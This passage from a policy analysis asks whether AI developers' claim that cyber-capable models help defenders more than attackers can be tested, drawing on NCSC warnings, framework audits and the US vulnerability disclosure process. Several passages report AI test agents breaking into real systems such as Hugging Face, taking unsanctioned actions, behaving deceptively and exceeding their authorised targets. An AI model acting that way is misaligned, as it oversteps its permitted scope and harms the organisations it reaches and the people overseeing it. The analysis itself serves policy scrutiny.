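The PHP flaws are consistent with Mosk's finding that attackers ignored the Glasswing firms' extra disclosures. PHP's developers aren't among his 13 organisations, and his exploitation data, which end on 28 October, exclude flaws that attackers had had only a week to use. But a flaw in a language that runs most websites is a far better target than the average flaw, and a few such cases could outweigh thousands of disclosures that attackers never exploit.

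### Harm without a human attacker

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, carried out by OpenAI's test agents, is one of the best-established cases of AI causing cyber harm. Unlike in the PHP case, AI's role is not in doubt, because both Hugging Face and OpenAI have acknowledged what happened.

This was one of several such cases. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means. In August, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, described unsanctioned actions and "in some cases, human-like deceptive behaviour". He warned that detecting such incidents after they happen would not be enough.

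These incidents should count as a harm of building a model to help defenders, whether or not the developer releases it. The size of that harm is unclear because nobody has published both the number of evaluations and the number that led to escapes. The known cases seem to have done limited damage.

### How the NCSC's view has changed

The NCSC used to be fairly optimistic about the long run. In 2025, The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'* reported Whitehouse's prediction that companies unable to use AI for defence would suffer "quite a painful correction", but the country would end up far better off. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduced a post, written with the NCSC, on how organisations could prepare now to "retain a defender advantage" as AI improved.

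That optimism depended on defences improving. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC judged it almost certain that a divide would open between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that didn't. If defences failed to improve, it saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers.

In September 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gave a reason to doubt that defenders would keep up in the near term. An attacker's AI agent can tell whether it has succeeded, because the exploit works or it doesn't, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender's agent often gets no such signal, and it acts on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A human therefore has to approve each step, so defenders can't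 use AI as freely as attackers can.

This doesn't contradict Mosk's results, which concern searching code for flaws. That is the part of defence most like attack, because a model can often check its own answer and a mistake breaks nothing. Chismon's argument applies to the later steps, such as installing fixes, blocking traffic and isolating machines. If both are right, AI will keep finding flaws faster than organisations can act on them.

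In November, the Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reported a sharper warning from Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, of a possible "unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" within months. He blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long, rather than new kinds of attack.

On 1 December, Peter Haigh responded to the Zero Energy test, in which two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated network. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argued that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations." Help Net Security reports that Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. He expected open-weight models to be as capable as Astra during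 2027. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix flaws within hours rather than days. By comparison, US federal agencies had weeks to deal with Copy Fail.

Haigh acknowledged that his advice wasn't new, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) quotes him as saying that the tools to protect the UK already exist. So defenders could still hold their ground by doing what the NCSC has long recommended, but they have much less time to do it, and many haven't started.

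The NCSC's judgement carries weight because the agency sees incidents that others don't. But its December view of what models can do rests heavily on the Zero Energy simulation, in which AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Haigh also didn't offer a net assessment, which would have required weighing the danger to British companies against whatever Microsoft, Cisco and others had fixed in their products since April.

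### Which inputs now have a measured value?

The evidence for defenders' gains is better in quality, but the evidence for attackers' gains is closer to actual harm. Mosk had a comparison group, a complete public record and several checks on his assumptions, but his most precise measurement was the number of flaws that firms published. The evidence on attackers includes real victims, but it has no comparison group and usually no total, and many of the claims come from companies that sell defences. Defenders' gains are easier to count because vendors publish their fixes while successful intruders try not to be noticed, so the easier count doesn't show that defenders are ahead.

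The table sets out what a net-risk estimate needs and what each input had by early December 2026.

| Input | Best evidence | Measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra flaws that defenders find | Disclosures up about 120% against Chinese firms, about 40% against large non-Chinese firms (Mosk) | Yes, for 13 large organisations with restricted access |
| Time vendors take to write a fix | No slowdown detected (Mosk) | Yes, for flaws already disclosed |
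| Time until users install the fix | Individual cases such as Copy Fail | Not for any model's release |
| Fall in attackers' chance of success (d) | Number of exploited flaws unchanged, with wide uncertainty (Mosk) | No |
| Rise in attempts (a) | "Marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (NCSC) | No |
| Rise in attackers' chance of success (s) | Simulated networks and a few reported cases | Only in simulations |
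| Added damage per break-in | None | No |
| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Forecast of AI-powered ransomware against UK critical infrastructure by 2028 (NCSC) | No |
| Harm by models with no human attacker | Incidents at four developers in summer 2026 | Cases, but no rate |

There is at least a possible baseline for measuring how much attackers have gained. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* (2026) reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, gave support in 337 of them and classed 80 as nationally significant. That year ended just before the NCSC noticed the rise in AI-assisted attacks, so next year's figures will be worth comparing with these. The comparison won't isolate the effect of any one model, because attackers and defenders will both have had several new ones by then, and victims often can't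 tell whether an intruder used AI.

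## Is the defender-benefit argument an unfalsifiable escape clause?

Nobody has measured how much any release reduced attackers' success, so nobody can show that a developer was wrong to expect a benefit. Suppose a developer releases a dangerous model because it expects defenders to gain more than attackers, and break-ins then rise from 10,000 a year to 12,000. The developer can say there would have been 14,000 without its model. If break-ins fall to 9,000 instead, it can take the credit. A claim that fits every outcome is unfalsifiable, and a policy that lets a company rely on such a claim contains an escape clause.

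Nobody appears to have called the defender-benefit argument "unfalsifiable" in print, either for cyber releases or for the risk-benefit wording in safety frameworks. Critics have made parts of the charge separately, often while discussing other topics, such as vague thresholds or one company's power over a technology. Together, they argue that benefit and harm have no common unit, that developers set no standard in advance, that developers seldom check the benefits they forecast, that developers profit from the releases they judge, and that the baseline changes whenever a rival releases a model.

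### Missing units and missing bars

A developer can't subtract a benefit from a harm it has never quantified. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that no company states its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. Meta received a score of 10% for stating its hope that its approach would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits.

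The companies mostly state their capability thresholds and safeguard standards in words rather than numbers. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for quantifying their capability thresholds, and none scored above 10% for setting a numerical standard for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. They did much better at explaining how they decide whether to go ahead, with ten scoring at least 50%. An outsider can therefore often learn who will decide, but not what result would lead them to decide against going ahead.

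A developer can also remove a threshold entirely. According to the same study, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on cyber tests. xAI published the final framework in August without those thresholds. It may have had a good reason, but it didn't make it easy to tell whether it dropped them because its model had just exceeded them.

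These marks are based on what companies had published, so a company with strict private rules and a short public document would score badly. The researchers call their criteria an aspirational benchmark and admit that reasonable people might score some passages differently. They assessed how companies handle risk in general, and none of their main findings is about defenders.

Their appendix quotes what may be the closest thing to a written escape clause. In an older version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that defensive use of AI might make a stricter cyber standard unnecessary. Anthropic has since dropped its cyber category, so we won't learn what evidence it would have accepted.

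### Forecasts that few people check

Early in Project Glasswing, the security firm VulnCheck found one entry in the public catalogue of flaws that it could tie directly to the programme, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Anthropic's count in May was more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Mosk's estimate implied about 470 extra disclosures a month. All three figures could be accurate, because they count different things at different times, but people could have chosen among them to support calling the programme either a failure or a success.

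Mosk's study is the exception, a careful check by an outsider. He could do it because the catalogue is public and Anthropic had named its launch partners. A similar check would be much harder for Daybreak, whose thousands of users OpenAI hasn't listed.

Some doubt that Mythos Preview was a large advance. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, public models. If so, some of the benefit that Anthropic attributed to Mythos Preview existed without it, as did some of the danger. But reproducing a known example is easier than finding it first, so Aisle's result doesn't settle how large the advance was.

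Companies also make few commitments to monitor the conditions a forecast depends on. Ten of the 12 companies in SaferAI's assessment scored 10% or less for monitoring risk outside the model, such as changes in what attackers can do. If attackers became faster or cheaper to equip six months after a release, most frameworks wouldn't require the developer to detect the change.

### A judge with something to sell

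Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview prompted the most direct complaints about who decides. Fortune (2026) observed that one company was effectively choosing who got one of the most advanced cyber capabilities ever developed, and that some security experts wanted every defender to have it. Schneier's blog argued that Anthropic has limited staff, money and expertise, that it will miss things, and that people who had no say will suffer the consequences. It concluded that release decisions are more than one company's responsibility and will probably lead to regulation.

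A developer earns money when it releases a model, and the people who decide whether to release it usually run the company. Other risky industries partly separate these roles, with risk officers and auditors who don't answer to the sales side. In SaferAI's assessment of 12 companies, the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit. All 12 scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators write and publish their findings without interference.

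Commercial motives do surface around launches. Below its headline, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) says OpenAI released the model "anyway" because it had taken "years of research and big bets". OpenAI's formal reason was that its safeguards were sufficient. Money already spent doesn't make a model safer, but it can make a doubtful safeguard look adequate to the person who approved the spending.

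A developer's conflict of interest can also lead it to exaggerate danger. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* quotes two experts who think organisations have good reasons to do this. One of them, Swire, says security chiefs and vendors have a rational incentive to stress severe consequences, even if they privately expect much less. The other notes that organisations rarely lose business "by predicting calamity". A developer that announces its model is too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable the model is, and it can still sell access to selected firms. So self-interest doesn't automatically favour the widest release, and a developer's alarm needs checking as much as its optimism.

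### A baseline that rivals can move

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that OpenAI's framework encourages more tolerance of dangerous releases once another developer has made one, provided that certain conditions hold. Other companies' frameworks have similar wording. According to SaferAI, Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, and Google DeepMind added a clause about competitors in version 3 of its framework. According to the study, the Frontier Model Forum argues for flexibility on the grounds that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage when rivals proceed with weaker safeguards.

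A moving baseline is worse when a developer also counts defenders' gains. Suppose a model would let criminals break into ten more companies a year and help defenders prevent eight break-ins, for a net harm of two break-ins. If a rival releases a similar model and criminals could manage eight of the ten anyway, the developer's marginal harm falls to two. If the developer still counts all eight prevented break-ins, its release seems to prevent six on balance.

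But defenders can use the rival's model too. If that model also gives them four fifths of their gain, the developer's release adds only 1.6 of the eight and still does slightly more harm than good. Any rule that counts less harm because of a rival's release has to count less benefit by the same logic. None of the rival-relative clauses SaferAI's researchers describe includes that correction.

### What would have stopped each release?

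If defender benefit could excuse any release, we should see developers using it in 2026 to justify releases despite warnings. A simple test is to ask, for each release, what observation, stated beforehand, would have stopped it.

The test should include only decisions that depended on a model's cyber ability. That excludes the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported by Hale (2026) in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, although it at first looks like strong evidence that dangerous models do get stopped. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal in September 2026, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That is a problem with the model's own behaviour, and nobody weighed the benefit to defenders against it.

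| Decision | What could have stopped it | How clearly the developer said so in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Public release of GPT-5.3-Codex | A judgement that safeguards were insufficient | Required by the framework, with no published pass mark |
| Public release of Mythos Preview | Important software not yet being strong enough | Said openly, and the release didn't happen, but with no measure of "strong enough" |
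| Access to Mythos Preview for selected firms | Leaked access, or partners who didn't repair flaws | No public condition found |
| Public release of Astra | Critical ability without sufficient safeguards | Ability defined in detail, sufficiency left to OpenAI |
| Access to GPT-6 Cyber for vetted customers | Misuse by customers, or little repair work | No public condition found |

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the best evidence against the charge. *Claude Mythos #2*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises Anthropic's position as being that the model was too dangerous to make widely available until the most important software was in a much stronger state. Anthropic could have argued, as some experts did, that every defender needed the model, but it didn't. However, its condition for wider release is vague. "Much stronger" could mean that browsers have fewer known flaws or that hospitals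 have replaced their old servers, and Anthropic could declare either one sufficient.

Astra also counts against the charge, though less clearly. OpenAI partially paused work on the model in August, as ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* reported. The pause followed from a definition of Critical that OpenAI had written in advance, so the condition did restrict its work. OpenAI then released the model publicly within four weeks, based on its own judgement of its safeguards. Adding defences after its testers found new jailbreaks was sensible, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell how bad a result would have had to be to cancel the launch.

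The charge of unfalsifiability fits the restricted programmes better. Defender benefit was the reason for giving firms Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Cyber, so some evidence about defenders should have been able to stop the release. Resilient Cyber relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor. Vetting is supposed to prevent that, yet Anthropic expanded the programme in June. Perhaps the breach did little harm, but without a limit set beforehand, outsiders cannot tell whether it was minor or Anthropic simply decided to carry on.

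The same gap appears in OpenAI's figures for how often its models exceeded their permitted targets, which were 5.51% of test runs for GPT-5.6-Cyber and 0.07% for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents staying within the researcher's scope as a main feature of the new model. OpenAI also opened the older model to every approved Red customer on the day it published the comparison, so any rate it would consider disqualifying in that test is evidently above 5.51%.

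So developers stated their conditions about dangerous ability fairly clearly, those about safeguards vaguely, and those about defenders' gains hardly at all. The last gap mattered little for the public releases, because the official case for them didn't rest on defenders' gains.

### Thresholds need judgement too

Proponents of the defender-benefit argument can answer that capability thresholds are no more rigorous. Those thresholds rely on words like "significant" and "meaningful", so a company that wants to release a model can always judge that the model's help to attackers is not meaningful. If vagueness disqualifies claims about benefit, it should also disqualify most of the thresholds that SaferAI's researchers marked down.

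This is a fair point, but the two kinds of vagueness differ in when people can challenge them. People can argue about whether Astra met OpenAI's definition of Critical by looking at test results, and Irregular's finding that it never broke a fully hardened target gave sceptics evidence to use before the public had the model. A claim that thousands of organisations will install fixes sooner can't be tested in the same way before release. A loose threshold is also easier to apply cautiously, as OpenAI did when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof that it had reached that level. A developer could apply the same caution to benefits only by assuming that they are small.

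A better reply is that ignoring benefit doesn't remove the trade-off. OpenAI still weighs benefit against risk whenever it decides how strict Astra's filters should be, even if its framework doesn't mention benefit. The blog post *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* makes the general point that whoever decides on a release has to judge who will benefit more, and from which form of release. It adds that tighter restrictions also affect start-ups and independent researchers who build tools for defenders. An unwritten judgement is harder to check, so keeping benefit out of the written record could hide the escape clause without removing it.

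The argument for caution can be unfalsifiable too. If a developer withholds a model and no disaster follows, the developer can say withholding worked. If a disaster follows anyway, the developer can say a release would have made things worse. The harm from withholding may go unnoticed until someone needs the model, as Hugging Face's responders did in July.

Caution still has an advantage because a developer can reverse it. A company that regrets withholding a model for three months can then release it, but it can't recall open weights once they are out, and even withdrawing a hosted model doesn't erase the exploits that people have already written with it.

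### How the US government weighs the same trade-off

U.S. officials have for years weighed the offensive value of software flaws against the defensive value of fixing them, one flaw at a time. When an agency such as the National Security Agency (NSA) finds a zero-day, it can tell the software's maker, who can then fix the flaw for everyone, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it for spying, police work or military operations. A Belfer Center paper describes this choice as a dilemma. The government makes the choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which it first acknowledged publicly in 2014. "Equities" here means different agencies' interests in the outcome.

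The US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) is the public charter for deciding whether to disclose the flaws that agencies find or keep them secret. An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat notifies the other agencies, and any with an interest in the flaw can argue for disclosure or secrecy. A review board tries to reach agreement, and votes if it can't. Its members include intelligence agencies, which may want to use the flaw, and departments such as Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury, which have more reason to want it fixed.

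The board works from a published list of questions. On the defensive side, these include how widely people use the product, how severe the flaw is, how likely others are to discover it, and how many machines would remain unpatched more than a year after a fix. The board also asks whether enough people would install the patch to offset the harm of alerting attackers to the flaw, a question close to the dispute over AI releases. On the other side, it asks how useful the flaw is for intelligence or law enforcement and whether the agency has another way to get the same result. It also considers the government's relations with industry and with other countries.

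The charter relies on a default rather than a formula or a common unit. The government should disclose a flaw unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it, so an agency that wants to keep a flaw secret has to make the case for it. Agencies must also reconsider each year any flaw they have kept secret.

A scorecard from the Council on Foreign Relations gave the charter passing marks for its criteria, procedure and yearly review, but failed it on legal force because an agreement among agencies is weaker than an executive order. Others objected to the exemptions. One critic told Dark Reading that the exemption for flaws bought under non-disclosure agreements was a problem because such agreements are reportedly common in the market for flaws. Third Way, a think tank, later proposed seven steps to make the process more transparent and accountable.

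Secrecy is the deepest problem. The Shadow Brokers group badly damaged trust in the government's handling of software flaws when it leaked NSA exploits, though the exploits dated from 2013, before the White House took charge of the process. Congress has since added some checks. The statute, as reproduced by congress.wiki, requires a report to the intelligence committees at least once a year, with an unclassified appendix giving the number of flaws disclosed and the number known to have been patched. Intelligence agencies must also report, within 30 days, any significant change to their criteria for submitting flaws. A similar rule for AI developers would have covered a case like the disappearance of xAI's thresholds.

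Even insiders can't verify the benefit of each choice. In its published case for the process, the White House conceded that the government can't see much of what its adversaries have found, so its disclosures are unlikely to fix the vulnerabilities those adversaries are using. The process therefore doesn't make the judgement falsifiable, but it does require people with opposing interests to answer the same questions and to review the answer every year.

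The analogy is limited because disclosing a flaw mostly helps defenders once they have patched it, while releasing a model helps both sides from the first day. A default in favour of disclosure therefore favours defence, but the same default can't simply be applied to model releases. The board also rules on one flaw at a time, while GPT-6 Cyber wrote exploits for 948 flaws in one kernel, so the board's judgements about a whole tool would be far less certain.

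### Making the claim checkable

Several changes could make the defender-benefit argument falsifiable, and most already exist in some form. Each would have changed some decisions in 2026 but not others.

A developer could write down its benefit claim before release, with a quantity, a group of users, a period and a comparison. A hypothetical claim might read, "Within six months, vetted members will install fixes for 2,000 serious flaws on 80% of the machines they manage, twice as many fixes as in the previous six months." Anthropic published no claim like this for Glasswing that outsiders could test. HumanXAI (2026), a small website, listed what would have to be true for Anthropic's approach to be right. Its conditions include that partners use their access defensively, that similar capabilities spread in about six months or less, and that $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source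 security are enough to make a meaningful difference. Only the condition about six months is precise enough to be proved false.

Developers would have an incentive to write claims they are sure to meet, so a written claim is useful only if it concerns something close to harm, such as attacks. If Anthropic had promised 1,000 extra published flaws in six months, Mosk's estimate suggests it would have delivered nearly three times that many. The evidence so far would not have supported a promise of fewer attacks on its partners' products.

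Some claims rest on secret evidence. Anthropic, for example, said it had found thousands of zero-days that it couldn't describe without helping attackers. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* explains how a hash commitment can help. The company runs its confidential report through a function that produces a short string of characters, and publishes the string. When the flaws are fixed, it publishes the report, and anyone can check that the same function produces the same string. This proves that the company had the report on the earlier date, but not that the flaws were serious. A company could also leave embarrassing reports unpublished unless it had to give a publication date with each string.

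The developer also has to choose its measures before the results arrive, or it will be tempted to pick whichever came out best. *CyberDualEval* (2026), one candidate, scores a model on how well it helps with legitimate security work and on whether it refuses requests that would advance an attack, across security analysis, proof-of-concept code and exploits. A developer could commit to a minimum on each score, so that a very helpful model would still fail if it refused too little. But the benchmark tests only what the model does when asked, not who asks or whether anyone installs the fix. It would have been informative for Astra's public version, but OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to comply with requests that would advance an attack when they come from vetted customers, so a low refusal score would be the intended result.

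For a restricted model, repairs and leaks are the better measures. OpenAI reported how many Linux flaws GPT-6 Cyber exploited, and The Vanguard USA relays a figure of $1.2 million for the whole search, or roughly $1,300 per exploit. Those numbers measure output and cost. A count of machines that received the resulting fixes would better measure the benefit to defenders, and the US statute already calls for the government to provide a cruder figure of this kind.

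An outside assessor could check the claim. At present, most outside testing concerns attack. The UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular measured what Astra could break, but no outside body measured what it would help to repair. An assessor could judge before release whether the claim is specific enough to be proved wrong, and months later whether it had been. The later judgement would need data from customers about what they patched, which vetted programmes could make a condition of membership.

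The assessor's independence would need protection. SaferAI's researchers found that G42, an Emirati company, commits to yearly external audits of its framework, while Anthropic's policy had a compliance review roughly once a year that covered procedure but not results. An auditor hired by the developer also wants to be hired again. The review board in Washington suggests the alternative of including organisations that bear the losses. A panel with a hospital group and a few open-source maintainers would at least hear from the people who, according to Schneier's blog, have no say. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* objects to letting this episode concentrate control over AI, and such a panel would partly meet that objection.

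With an expiry date, the developer's permission would lapse after a fixed period unless the evidence supported renewal, so a forecast could not justify access indefinitely. A yearly term, like that of the federal review, would be too long, because open-weight models have tended to catch up in four to seven months. But six months may be too short. A six-month term for Glasswing would have ended in early October, before the end of the period Mosk's data covers, so the company would have had to decide on renewal without the best study of its own programme. Regular reporting by members would help more than a longer term.

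Expiry also has drawbacks. Defenders who have built a model into their work would lose it if the paperwork were late, as allied governments found when Washington restricted Anthropic's models in June. Expiry wouldn't work for open weights, because nobody can withdraw them. Their developers would have to produce convincing evidence of the benefit before release or not rely on it at all.

Whether the defender-benefit argument is an escape clause depends on the default when evidence is missing, as it usually is for now. If developers may assume a benefit without evidence, the argument remains an escape clause whatever else is fixed. A stricter default would count an unproven benefit as zero. In 2026, that rule would not have affected the public release of Astra, which OpenAI justified by its safeguards. It would have blocked Glasswing and GPT-6 Cyber, because nobody can show what a tool does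 for defenders until some defenders have it.

A workable default would therefore depend on scale. A developer could use a forecast alone to justify giving a small vetted group access, with tight security and a limit on leaks, but could widen the group only after showing that the first members had fixed flaws. Anthropic's first step, which gave access to a dozen launch partners and some 40 other organisations, fits that rule. Its second doesn't, because Anthropic added about 150 more organisations after eight weeks, when most of the 10,000 flaws its partners had found were still undisclosed.
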